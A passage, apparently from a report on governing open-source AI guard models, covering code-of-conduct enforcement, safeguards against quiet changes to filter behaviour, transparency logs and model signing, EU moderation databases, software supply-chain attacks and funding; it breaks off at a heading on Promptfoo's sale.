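The group has at least three volunteers, who try to decide by consensus. According to the 2026 post, if they can't agree, the next step is a two-thirds vote among members without a conflict of interest, and then a referral to the board. In Django's *Reporting Guide*, the case goes straight to the board without a vote. An accused person would want to know which version applies. When someone is in danger or the harassment is ongoing, members can restrict a person's access before they agree on a decision.

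**Conflicts of interest.** Members must step aside if they took part in the incident, or if they have a personal relationship or share an employer with someone involved. The Python Software Foundation's conduct group checks for conflicts before it calls the meeting and invites only members without one. This order seems better, because a conflicted member who attends the first discussion can influence it before stepping aside.

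Django's penalties for breaking its code of conduct start with a private warning and rise to a suspension of 30 to 90 days, a longer suspension with conditions, and then a permanent ban. The group that enforces the code can skip steps in severe cases. These graded penalties resemble those that Ostrom found in lasting fisheries and irrigation systems.

Anyone directly involved can appeal the working group's decision to the board. But the board's president always sits on the working group, and two other board members currently do too. Unless they step aside, three of the people who made a decision can help review it. A small project could avoid this by asking another project's committee to hear its appeals.

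In its records, the group gives each case and each accused person a code name, and it keeps the real names in a separate spreadsheet that fewer people can open. This lets the group notice repeat offenders without spreading their names.

Django publishes yearly figures on its code of conduct enforcement. In 2025, its code of conduct group received four reports and met twelve times, according to the *Transparency Report 2025*. Two reports led to suspensions, and the group passed another to the organisers of a local event.

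Longer records suggest that heavy penalties are rare. Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, lists 106 reports between 2020 and 2025 in its *Code of Conduct Report 2025*. Over the same period, it issued 23 warnings, four suspensions and two bans. Readers can't tell from such figures whether the decisions were fair, and a fall in reports may mean either that people behave better or that they have stopped expecting help. Django attributed its own fall in reports partly to a new moderation team that deals with minor matters directly.

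### What happens after adoption

For *Beyond Adoption*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected codes of conduct from 158,735 GitHub repositories. They report in their slides that 77.4% of the repositories had never updated their code of conduct. An old code may still be good, but the people named in it may have left the project. More than a quarter of the files contained no email address, although nearly all of those linked to a website that might have one.

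The researchers then tested whether adopting a code changes who takes part. They formed 4,684 pairs, each with one project that had adopted a code before 2020 and one that hadn't. Both projects in a pair used the same main programming language, had started within four weeks of each other, and had similar numbers of contributors, changes and stars (GitHub's bookmarks). They also had similar growth in newcomers during the three weeks before adoption. The researchers measured how much more the adopters changed than their partners. The table converts their results into rough percentages.

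| Months before and after adoption | Extra newcomers | Extra departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% |
| 6 | 9% | 2%, within chance |
| 12 | 11% | 6%, within chance |

Sun and colleagues conclude that adopting a code of conduct attracts newcomers and that some existing contributors leave soon afterwards, but that it has little effect on departures in the long run. The gain in newcomers is partly due to a decline among projects without a code. Over twelve months, after adjusting for size, age and other differences, those projects attracted about 10% fewer newcomers than before, while the adopters stayed roughly level.

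The evidence on departures is weaker. The study counted contributors as having left if they were active in one period and made no changes in the next, so in the one-month comparison a long holiday counts as a departure. The twelve-month estimate is larger than the three-month one, but it is based on only about 850 pairs. The study therefore doesn't rule out a lasting rise in departures.

A project might also adopt a code as part of a wider effort to welcome people, and that effort could bring in newcomers even if nobody reads the code. The researchers adjusted for some signs of such an effort, such as a guide for contributors, but three weeks of similar growth is weak evidence for a comparison over a year. The study gives some reason to expect that a code would bring a safety tool a few more contributors. It gives little reason to expect better behaviour, because it did not measure harassment,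 which most codes are meant to prevent.

### The restriction on Kent Overstreet

Enforcement gets harder when the project needs the accused person's work. Kent Overstreet was the lead developer of bcachefs, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that organises files on a disk). In 2024 he quarrelled with another kernel maintainer over what should happen when a program makes a memory request that must not fail and the kernel can't meet it. The other maintainer suggested killing the program. Overstreet thought this could freeze the whole machine and create a security hole.

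The committee later described one of his messages as "written abuse of another community member". It asked him to apologise publicly, but he refused. He told the committee that he had settled the matter privately with the other maintainer, and had sent it copies of their messages, according to It's FOSS.

Overstreet gave his side in *Trouble in the kernel* (2024). He admitted losing his temper but thought an apology should stay personal, and he objected that the committee would discuss nothing else. In his view, the same maintainer had delayed an earlier project for nearly a year without engaging with its design, and a rule against rudeness did not address this. He also accused one committee member of threatening his career and of insulting other developers in casual conversation. These accusations rest on his word, and he reminded readers that they had not heard the other maintainer's side.

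Kernel developers work on public mailing lists, so other people had read the abusive message but could not see a private apology. The committee based its case on these readers. In its decision, quoted in Phoronix's *Linux CoC Announces Decision Following Recent Bcachefs Drama*, the committee told Overstreet that he had not restored the community's confidence that it could hold technical discussions "without the fear of personal attacks".

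The kernel had no written rules on penalties when Overstreet wrote the message, according to heise online's *Linus Torvalds suspends Bcachefs developer for code-of-conduct violation*. The committee published a draft on November 14, 2024, and the rules entered the kernel's documentation the following Wednesday evening. Overstreet posted his account a few hours later. By then Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel, had told Overstreet that he would not take his changes for version 6.13 because of an open conduct issue. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board then approved the committee's recommendation to decline all of Overstreet's pull requests (requests to accept a batch of changes) for that development cycle.

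Under the new rules, two-thirds of the board's voting members must support a ban, and committee members who also sit on the board can't vote. These protections are sensible, but a committee that writes its penalties during a dispute will look as if it wrote them to target the accused, even if the text is reasonable. In the committee's defence, neither of its demands was entirely new. Reports from the Linux kernel Code of Conduct Committee show that it publicly threatened someone with a ban in the period to April 2021 and closed a case with a public apology in 2022.

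A public statement that the two men had settled their quarrel might have met both concerns. According to Overstreet, a committee member proposed such a statement and he agreed, but the member then asked for the public apology as well.

Overstreet answered the decision with a brief apology. Bcachefs stayed in the kernel until the following year. Torvalds marked it "externally maintained" in August 2025 (Corbet, 2025, *Bcachefs goes to "externally maintained"*) and later removed it from version 6.18. He gave a practical reason in a note quoted in Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 6.18 to Ship Without Bcachefs*. Users could by then install the filesystem as a separate module, and the copy inside the kernel was out of date.

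The 2024 penalty worked because Torvalds controlled what entered the kernel and cooperated. In a guard-model project where the accused person owns the repository, a committee could vote for the same penalty but couldn't enforce it. The penalty also delayed improvements for people who used bcachefs. Before a project suspends the only maintainer who can retrain its model, it should find someone else who can submit urgent fixes.

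The committee received 29 reports between September 2018 and March 2024, many of them from people unhappy that a maintainer had rejected their code. In one six-month period, these complaints made up five of the six reports. Under the kernel's rules, rejecting code isn't a violation. A guard-model project should expect similar complaints from users whose messages the filter blocks, and would do well to give them a separate channel for disputed labels.

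### Contributions written by AI

Django's new code of conduct includes a section on AI-generated content. Contributors must take responsibility for what they post, revise it to reflect their own understanding, and check its accuracy. Misuse counts as a violation. The section does not ban AI or require people to disclose its use.

This is about as far as a volunteer project can enforce such a rule. A reviewer can tell that a change is wrong, or that its contributor can't explain it, but usually can't tell who or what wrote it. A total ban on AI would therefore mainly affect people honest enough to admit using it. A project overwhelmed by machine-written submissions can limit how many each newcomer has open at once, since that doesn't require knowing who or what wrote them.

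For a guard model, where the training labels come from matters more than where the code comes from. Suppose the project asks volunteers from a survivors' forum to label messages, and one of them has a chatbot do it. The labels may look careful, but they will train the model on the chatbot's judgments of harm instead of the survivors'.

Spot checks can help with quality. If a tenth of a contributor's labels are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 at random will find at least one error 99.5% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 64%. These checks don't reveal who did the labelling. Maintainers could also compare the labels with those of popular chatbots. A match that included the chatbots' typical mistakes would be a good reason to question the contributor, but it wouldn't prove that a chatbot did the labelling, because people make some of the same mistakes.

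### How enforcement fails

The simplest failure is that nobody enforces the code. An outsider can test this by sending a question to the reporting address and waiting a week for a reply. A missing address is a bad sign, as is a committee list that still names people who left the project years ago.

Enforcers sometimes depend on the accused. A committee appointed by the lead maintainer can handle a complaint about a rude newcomer but will struggle with one about the lead maintainer. The removals at RubyGems raised a similar problem, because the organisation that carried them out also paid for the service. The kernel's committee has an unusually good rule for votes, but three of its four members have Linux Foundation email addresses. One of the three is the mediator, whom the rules describe as a neutral third party. This would make a complaint against a senior Linux Foundation employee difficult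 to handle, though it doesn't show bias. Python's limit of two councillors per employer would prevent such a majority.

Enforcers can also use a code selectively against people who disagree with them. Django's list of restricted behaviours includes "repeatedly arguing against already made decisions" and questioning others' intentions. The aim is presumably to stop people from wearing volunteers down, and the *Reporting Guide* says members may question a technical decision. But in a safety project, the most useful critic may be someone who keeps insisting that the filter treats a religion unfairly, or who asks whether a maintainer's employer wanted a change. A project that adopts this text should add an exception for criticism of what the tool flags.

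Outsiders can't easily tell whether a project enforces its code selectively. One sign is that critics are suspended for remarks that get maintainers only a private talk. Readers can't check for this in Fedora's table because it doesn't separate maintainers from other people. A large project could publish separate figures for the two groups, but Django's four reports a year are so few that separate figures might identify someone.

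Exhausted committees tend to fall behind. The kernel's committee is supposed to publish a summary every quarter, but it has usually published one every six months, and its March 2025 report covered a whole year. Django checks in with its volunteers each January and ends the membership of anyone who doesn't answer within a week, so people can leave without having to resign. Training may also help. All six members of the committee at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, have taken a course in responding to incidents, according to GNOME (2026). But training won't give them more time, and Django's committee met twelve times in a year with only four reports, which suggests that even a quiet year can take a lot of time.

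### A clause for safety tools

None of the specific restrictions in Django's code covers a courteous maintainer who quietly changes what a filter blocks. A safety project therefore needs a rule of its own. It might read:

1. This clause covers any change to the weights, policy text, categories or default settings, including the threshold, and any other change that alters the tool's answers on the public test set.
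2. Before a release, the maintainer who proposes the change must publish what it does, the reason for it, and the name of everyone who asked for it. The maintainer must also publish how many test messages move from allowed to flagged, and how many move the other way.
3. Maintainers must declare any employer, client, funder or investment that stands to gain or lose from the change. Anyone with such an interest may explain the change but may not approve it or vote on it.
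4. A security fix may go out first. The maintainers must then publish the same information within 14 days.
5. Anyone may report a breach, including people who have never contributed. Contributors and registered users elect three people and two substitutes to decide cases. None of them may be a maintainer, work for the host, or share an employer or major client with the accused.
6. After a first breach, the maintainers must publish the missing information within seven days or restore the previous version. A second breach within two years costs the responsible maintainer the right to publish releases for 90 days. Deliberate concealment can lead to removal.
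7. Criticising a change, however often, does not breach this code unless the critic threatens or abuses a person.

The table tries the clause on some likely cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A maintainer lowers the default threshold and tells nobody | A breach, which the test set may reveal |
| A maintainer approves the removal of a category that her employer's chatbot keeps failing | A breach, even if she declares her job |
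| A consultant does the same for his main client | A breach, because the rule includes clients |
| One person uploads new weights after losing a vote, and discloses everything | No breach here, though it breaks the charter |
| The host's board demands a stricter policy | The board is not bound, but the maintainer must name it |
| Retraining accidentally raises false alarms for one religion | No breach if the maintainers published honest test results |
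| A stranger retrains a copy to flag criticism of a government | Out of reach |

The test set has to be fairly large to reveal a quiet change. The lower threshold in the earlier example changed the result for one harmless message in a hundred. A test set of 100 randomly chosen harmless messages would miss this 37% of the time, while a set of 500 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

A narrower change could still go undetected. Suppose a maintainer adds a few hundred training examples that label criticism of one company as harassment, then announces that the model has "more training data". The announcement is true but incomplete. If the test set contains no messages about that company, the published counts will hardly change. Letting outsiders add test messages would help, because the company's critics would probably add some about it. But to show that the maintainer deliberately concealed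 something, the people deciding the case would need to know which examples were used in training and who added them.

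## Keeping logs and releases that outsiders can check

A record of who added which training examples is of little use if a maintainer accused of hiding a change, or a friend of theirs with an administrator's password, can edit it later. Outsiders also need to be able to read the record, but on GitHub they often can't because the site hides people's roles from them.

### Three logs for different readers

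A guard-model project needs separate audit logs for its own decisions, its releases and the messages that the tool flags.

| Log | What it contains | Who would read it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Votes, declared interests, and every change in who holds a control point | Contributors, people judging a complaint, companies choosing a tool |
| Releases | The exact code, weights, policy text and default settings of each version, and who approved and published it | Users' installation software, researchers repeating a test |
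| Decisions | What the tool flagged, with which weights, policy version and threshold, and whether a person overruled it | The person whose message it blocked, appeal staff, researchers, regulators |

The project can keep the governance and release logs itself. Each service that runs the tool has to keep its own decision log, because the project gives away the weights and never sees what the tool flags. Decision logs are also far larger. A governance log might gain fifty entries a year, while the filter in the earlier example flags 18,900 of every million messages even at the higher threshold.

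The logs are most useful together. Suppose a patients' forum blocks a post about insulin doses and the writer appeals. The appeal staff see in the decision log that version 14 of the filter scored the post 0.63, just above the threshold of 0.6. The release log shows that version 14 lowered the default threshold from 0.7. The governance log lists the maintainers who voted for the change and any interests they declared.

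This only works if nobody can swap the file behind the name "version 14". Each entry should therefore include a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. The common method SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash, whether the file holds one sentence or a whole guard model.

### How a transparency log works

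An ordinary log is a file that the server's administrator can edit. A transparency log is public, and its operator can add entries but can't change or remove one without detection. It usually uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single number.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and eight entries.

1. The operator takes the hash of each entry.
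2. The operator combines neighbouring hashes in pairs. In this example, that means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The hashes 12 and 45 give 36 + 315 = 351, so the result is 51.
3. The operator combines the results in the same way until only one number, the root, remains.

| Level | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 27, 64, 31, 58, 76 |
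| Pairs | 51, 38, 09, 06 |
| Groups of four | 19, 69 |
| Root | 40 |

An inclusion proof lets a reader check that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. For entry 3, whose hash is 83, the operator sends 27, 51 and 69. The reader combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, then 19 with 69 to get 40, which matches the published root. If the operator had altered entry 3 so that its hash became 84, the same steps would end in 03 instead of 40.

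A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since the reader's last visit. Suppose the log had six entries then and the reader saved its root, 20. The operator now sends 19, 09 and 06. The reader combines 19 with 09 to get 20, which matches the saved root. Next, the reader combines 09 with 06 to get 69, and 19 with 69 to get 40, the new root. The first six entries are therefore unchanged.

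If hashes had only two digits, an operator could easily find a false entry that gave the same root, but with SHA-256 this is practically impossible. Inclusion proofs also stay short, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Quipu-Log, a program for keeping such logs, uses this design so that an outside auditor can check one record without receiving terabytes of others.

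The operator regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, usually the time, and the operator's digital signature. If the operator later presents a different history, it will conflict with a tree head the operator has already signed.

### Witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing one with a doctored release only to the intended victim and the other to everybody else. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check, so the deception would go unnoticed unless the victim and the others compared roots.

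Witnesses are independent organisations that make this comparison. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, they check that a log only grows and help ensure that all its users see the same history. A witness stores the last tree head it saw and signs a new one only if the operator proves that it extends the old one. Users' software then rejects any tree head without enough witness signatures.

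This fails if the victim's software relies on one set of witnesses and the people monitoring the log rely on another. The operator could then show each set a different tree without anyone noticing, as a participant pointed out on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures.

Everyone should use the same list of witnesses and require signatures from more than half of them. If there are *n* witnesses and each tree head needs *k* signatures, two conflicting tree heads can both pass only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. If three of five witnesses must sign, the operator needs one dishonest witness to get conflicting tree heads accepted. If four must sign, the operator needs three. But the stricter rule blocks new releases when as few as two witnesses are offline, so a small project with unreliable volunteers may prefer to require three signatures.

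### The logs that already exist

The best-known transparency logs record certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. Certificate authorities issue these files. In 2011, attackers broke into one authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that at least two public logs have accepted it. This system, called Certificate Transparency, is effective largely because browsers enforce the logging requirement.

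Running such logs has been expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was spending close to a million dollars a year on computing for its logs. Each half-year's log took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and people trying to read a whole log sometimes overloaded it. A newer design stores the tree as small fixed files that are cheap to copy. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs on February 28, 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* confirms that it now runs only the new kind. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion*, on behalf of Google's Chrome team, that the browser stop requiring an entry in at least one old-style log.

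An operator can't repair a transparency log in place. In September 2025 a software bug put wrong data into two entries of a certificate log run by IPng, which had to retire the log and start another. An ordinary mistake, such as a misspelt name in a governance log, needs only a second entry that corrects the first.

A guard-model project can use Rekor, the public log of the open-source signing project Sigstore, instead of running its own log for releases. A maintainer can sign a file by logging in with an existing account, so there is no long-lived key to lose. Someone who steals the account can still produce a valid signature, but Rekor records it publicly, so the owner has a chance of noticing.

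Sigstore moved Rekor to the cheaper file-based design with version 2 in October 2025. Its *Rekor v2 GA* announced that witnesses would follow, and its *Releases* records that the developers enabled them in the software on November 10. In spring 2026, however, the Google team behind transparency.dev had test witnesses running but was still preparing its production one. A project that uses Rekor should check whether its users' software requires witness signatures. It should also store the inclusion proof with the release, because Sigstore periodically replaces the log and eventually turns the old one off.

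### Signing the weights

A guard model consists of several files, and an attacker could alter its default threshold by replacing a settings file without touching the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing all the files together, introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025). The signer makes a list of every file and its hash, then signs the list. NVIDIA signs each version of its published models this way. The standard also accepts a company's own certificates or a key that the project made itself, but those signatures don't automatically appear in a public log.

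Maruseac now works at OpenAI and leads OpenSSF's working group on AI. According to OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), nobody can find malicious code in a model just by looking at its weights, so the file's origin matters a great deal. The standard now also covers datasets and agent workflows.

In the earlier case of the secret training examples about one company, the project could build a Merkle tree from all its training examples and publish only the root with each release. In a dispute, the panel could ask for the examples about that company and use the published root to check that they were in the tree. The project would not have to publish any other examples.

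The root doesn't prove that the project trained the model on those examples and no others. To show that, someone would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and seldom reproduces the weights exactly, because small differences in hardware and the order of calculations change the result.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons each time they restrict someone's content or account. The Commission has published these statements since September 2023 in its *DSA Transparency Database*, which currently shows that 367 platforms submitted more than 3.8 billion of them in 180 days. Of the decisions, 43% were fully automated. The most common ground was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which readers can learn almost nothing about the violation.

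The vagueness dates from the database's launch. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.58 billion statements that eight large social media platforms made around the 2024 European elections. During the database's first 100 days, the platforms had put an average of 42.7% of their decisions in a catch-all category, and a year after the launch the figure was still 41.0%. In 12,010 statements, TikTok reported moderating content before it was published. X described 99% of its decisions as purely manual, yet reported making them on the day the content appeared. Most of these decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to detect by hand on that scale.

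The same study also shows that specific categories in a decision log can help outsiders explain a change in a platform's figures. When LinkedIn's figures jumped on September 11, 2024, the researchers could trace the jump to comments about 45 days old that contained election misinformation, because LinkedIn had used a specific category. They couldn't explain most of the other platforms' peaks.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the database with the summary reports that the same platforms must publish. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative over breaches of its terms in the second half of 2025, and its two columns should match.

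| Platform | In the database | In its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Readers can't tell from the gaps which figure is wrong, and the researchers suspect that separate teams interpreted the rules differently. X, for instance, sends the database only statements about illegal content. Its statements also arrived after a median delay of 30.9 days, compared with almost none at LinkedIn. Trujillo and colleagues recommend using software to check the summary reports against a fixed format before publication, and recording a hash of each file.

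Even a punctual, correctly formatted statement leaves out a lot. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a record of a decision should let its reader answer. The database's format covers four of them fully and two partly. It has no place for why the case was open to doubt, what the decision depends on, whether someone else could reach the same decision from the same material, or how to challenge it. The law does, however, require platforms to tell the affected user how to appeal. In a sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, only two mentioned any of the four missing points in their free text. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the result is only a rough indication.

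If a guard model has open weights and the log contains the hash of the weights, the policy version, the threshold and the settings, anyone who has the message can rerun the filter and see whether it gives the same answer. This isn't possible with a human moderator's decision. Rerunning a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-safeguard may give a different answer in borderline cases, which an appeal panel would also want to know.

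### Publishing decisions without exposing people

A service usually can't publish the messages its filter blocks, because they might contain a medical history, a threat that names the victim, or an illegal image. It also needs to protect the identity of anyone who reported a message. In a small forum, even the exact time of a report can reveal who made it.

| Method | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
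|---|---|---|
| Publish totals | Trends, and differences between languages or categories | Nobody can check a single decision |
| Remove names and details | The reasoning in individual cases | Distinctive wording may still identify the writer |
| Publish only hashes | Whether someone later changed a record | Outsiders learn nothing until they see the record itself |
| Let vetted researchers in | Whether the decisions were right | The service can delay or limit access |

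Totals are the safest to publish, but they can be hard to interpret. The first harmonised reports under the Digital Services Act were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). YouTube's report gave a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of users' content, which, taken literally, means the system caught about one violation in 670. The figure could equally be a reporting error, and readers can't tell which from the totals.

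Hashes need an extra step, because an outsider can guess a short message and test the guess against the hash. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>15</sup> possible five-word messages, and a computer testing ten billion a second would get through them in about 28 hours. The service should therefore add a long random number to each message before calculating the hash, and share that number only with the writer and the appeal panel. If the writer later asks the service to delete the message, it can delete the random number too. The hash left in the log would then be useless for testing guesses, though a data-protection authority might still object to keeping it.

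Of these methods, only vetted access lets outsiders judge the decisions themselves. The Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to give researchers certain data, but *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that the platforms' responses are typically slow and vague. A community that runs its own service could do better by setting a response deadline in its charter and letting researchers choose which cases they see.

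A service could combine these methods by publishing monthly totals and, each night, the root of a Merkle tree that covers the day's decisions. Vetted researchers could then pick random entries and ask for the full records, which the service could no longer alter to hide an embarrassing case.

The service could still leave decisions out of the tree. To help people detect omissions, it can give each person whose message it blocks a receipt with the record's hash, followed the next day by an inclusion proof. If the service left out 1% of its decisions at random and 500 people checked their receipts, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one of them would find an omission. Receipts don't help when a service hides a post without telling its writer.

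### Trivy, LiteLLM and XZ

Two attacks on widely used software offer a test of these methods. Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, scans other software for security holes. Many projects run it automatically through GitHub whenever their code changes. They usually refer to a version by its tag, a name that points to a particular copy of the code. Someone with the right permissions can move the tag to a different copy.

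In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged credential from Trivy's automated systems. The team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the remaining credentials to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). They also used an automated account to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself. The scans still produced normal results while the added code stole passwords and keys. The team caught the attack after just under three hours, but the attackers still had access and returned on March 22.

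The attack then spread to LiteLLM, which used Trivy to scan its code. LiteLLM lets software use many companies' AI models through one interface. On March 24 the attackers published two malicious versions of it directly on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* says in one place that these versions were available for about five hours and in another that they were gone within three. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it was locked to exact versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) lists packages from several other projects that the attackers also compromised.

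The XZ backdoor of 2024 took much longer to prepare. XZ is a compression tool that most Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other accounts, which had little history and may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 published a release with a hidden way into the machines that ran it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

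The table compares what three safeguards would probably have done. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same program.

| Safeguard | Trivy and LiteLLM | XZ |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency log of releases | Reveals the moved tags | Shows a normal release by an authorised maintainer |
| Two people must approve each release | Stops the attack if the rule covers automated accounts and the package site | Helps only if the second person is independent and examines the release |
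| Reproducible builds | May expose the false Trivy program, but not the moved tags | Expose the backdoor only if the rebuild starts from the public repository |

A release log should record one permanent hash for each version number. In the Trivy attack, such a log would have shown a second hash for 76 old version numbers, and installation software that checked the log could have blocked them. The log would have been less useful against the attackers' new version, because attackers with a project's credentials can add an entry that looks genuine.

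GitHub had signed many of the original changes, so the missing signatures on the attackers' replacements were evidence of tampering, but the affected systems evidently didn't check for signatures. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious versions. In different parts of its report, Aqua Security gives conflicting reasons why the last tag escaped. One is that GitHub's protection for locked releases saved it, and the other is that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers had used as their starting point. Maintainers thinking of relying on that protection would need to know which is true.

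During the attack, someone also deleted the public discussion of the first Trivy incident, according to StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*. A governance log should therefore have a copy outside the accounts it describes. Such a log could also have helped after March 1 if the team had used it to check off each credential on a list of control points as they replaced it. This would probably have been more useful than building a Merkle tree.

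A two-person rule for code changes wouldn't have been enough at Trivy, because the attackers used an automated account that could move tags and start releases. The rule has to apply at the last step before users receive the file. At XZ, the obvious second person was Collin, who had trusted Jia Tan for two years. If he had approved releases without examining them, the rule would only have added his name to the record. If the project had looked for someone else to share the work, the attackers might have supplied that person too.

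Reproducible builds would have caught the XZ attack only if they had started from the public repository. Jia Tan had put part of the attack in the archive that Linux distributors download, but not in the repository. A distributor who rebuilt the program from that archive would have got the same malicious program each time. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra part, although such archives often contain generated files, among which a small addition can be easy to miss. For a guard model, reproducible builds can protect the surrounding software but seldom the weights, because training is hard to repeat exactly.

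Users can also protect themselves by pinning the version they run to its exact hash. This would have protected them from the moved Trivy tags, but it also blocks later fixes. A compromise is to delay automatic updates by a day or two. That would have avoided the malicious releases of Trivy and LiteLLM, which lasted hours, but not those of XZ, which lasted weeks. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* describes a stricter response. The foundation disabled all outside GitHub actions it had allowed because their creators were verified, and required projects to request approval for the ones they needed.

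### False entries and absent readers

A transparency log makes it hard to change an entry, but the entry may have been false from the start. If a maintainer gives "fewer missed threats" as the reason for a change that her employer asked for, the log will preserve that false reason. In Brandes's tests, software checked 164 deliberately damaged copies of three invented records. It rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, even one in which the rule, its limits and the way to challenge the decision were blank. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their content and timing.

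Projects can make their logs more reliable by taking entries from people or systems with no stake in what the entries say. GitHub can automatically report a change of access, and an outside group can run the test set and publish the result. Projects still have to rely on what people say about the motive behind a change.

Accurate entries do no good if nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina apparently wanted them for internal tests, and all twelve went into public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells a service that alerts customers to false certificates, yet it didn't notice these until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had left them off for some of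 its own domains because there were too many to review. Staff then misjudged the first two direct reports.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check the log's structure and forget to check whether its entries are safe to rely on. Reading Rekor also takes some effort. Version 2 has no search index, so a maintainer who wants to know whether anyone has signed files in her name has to run a monitoring program.

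A small project should name two people to receive an alert for every new release and every change of access. At least one of them should not be a maintainer. With only a few dozen entries a year, they have no good reason to switch the alerts off. The project can test them by occasionally publishing a harmless release that nobody has approved and timing how long one of them takes to object.

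## Paying for the work without giving up control

Someone has to pay people to read alerts, retrain a guard model and answer complaints. Whoever pays gains influence over the tool, even if the charter gives them no vote.

### How money turns into control

A company that employs a maintainer decides what that person does during working hours. Suppose it pays three of a project's nine maintainers, and those three do most of the work because the other six are volunteers. The company has a third of the votes, but it can stop most of the work by reassigning its three employees.

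Donated computing gives the donor a similar kind of power. A cloud company may offer a guard-model project free time on its machines, usually as credits that work nowhere else. If the company doesn't renew the credits, the maintainers still hold all the keys and votes but can't train the next version.

Some foundations sell membership in tiers, and the top tier often comes with a board seat. Suppose five companies each pay $200,000 a year for a seat, while forty smaller ones each pay $10,000 and together elect one director. The five supply 71% of the money and hold 83% of the seats. Each of them pays twenty times as much as a small member and gets forty times the voting weight.

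Buying the company behind a project usually brings more control than any of these, because the buyer gets the project's accounts and name, and owns the company that employs its maintainers. Outside contributors have no say in the sale.

A project could avoid all this by taking hardly any money, but then it may end up like OpenSSL.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections between computers. By 2014, the web servers that typically used it ran about two-thirds of active websites. In April that year, Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. Most of the project's income came from contract work. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full-time, though Marquess thought it needed at least half a dozen.

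The Heartbleed flaw was a missing length check in OpenSSL. To keep a connection open, one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. Because OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The faulty code had been in released versions for two years.

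More money might not have prevented the mistake, since Henson had reviewed the change himself. But a larger team would have had a better chance of finding it during those two years.

Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which about a dozen technology companies each promised $100,000 a year for at least three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit. Because the money was pooled, OpenSSL didn't have to depend on a single company. OpenSSF later took over the initiative's role, and in 2022 the German government began funding the maintenance of widely used open-source software through its Sovereign Tech Fund. These programmes let some maintainers earn a living from work that companies had been using for free.

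These funding programmes did not reach everyone who needed help. Eight years after Heartbleed, Lasse Collin was still describing XZ as an "unpaid hobby project". The programmes also tend to choose software that many other programs already depend on, so a new safety tool with few users would probably have to find money elsewhere. Promptfoo, for example, raised venture capital.

### The sale of Promptfoo

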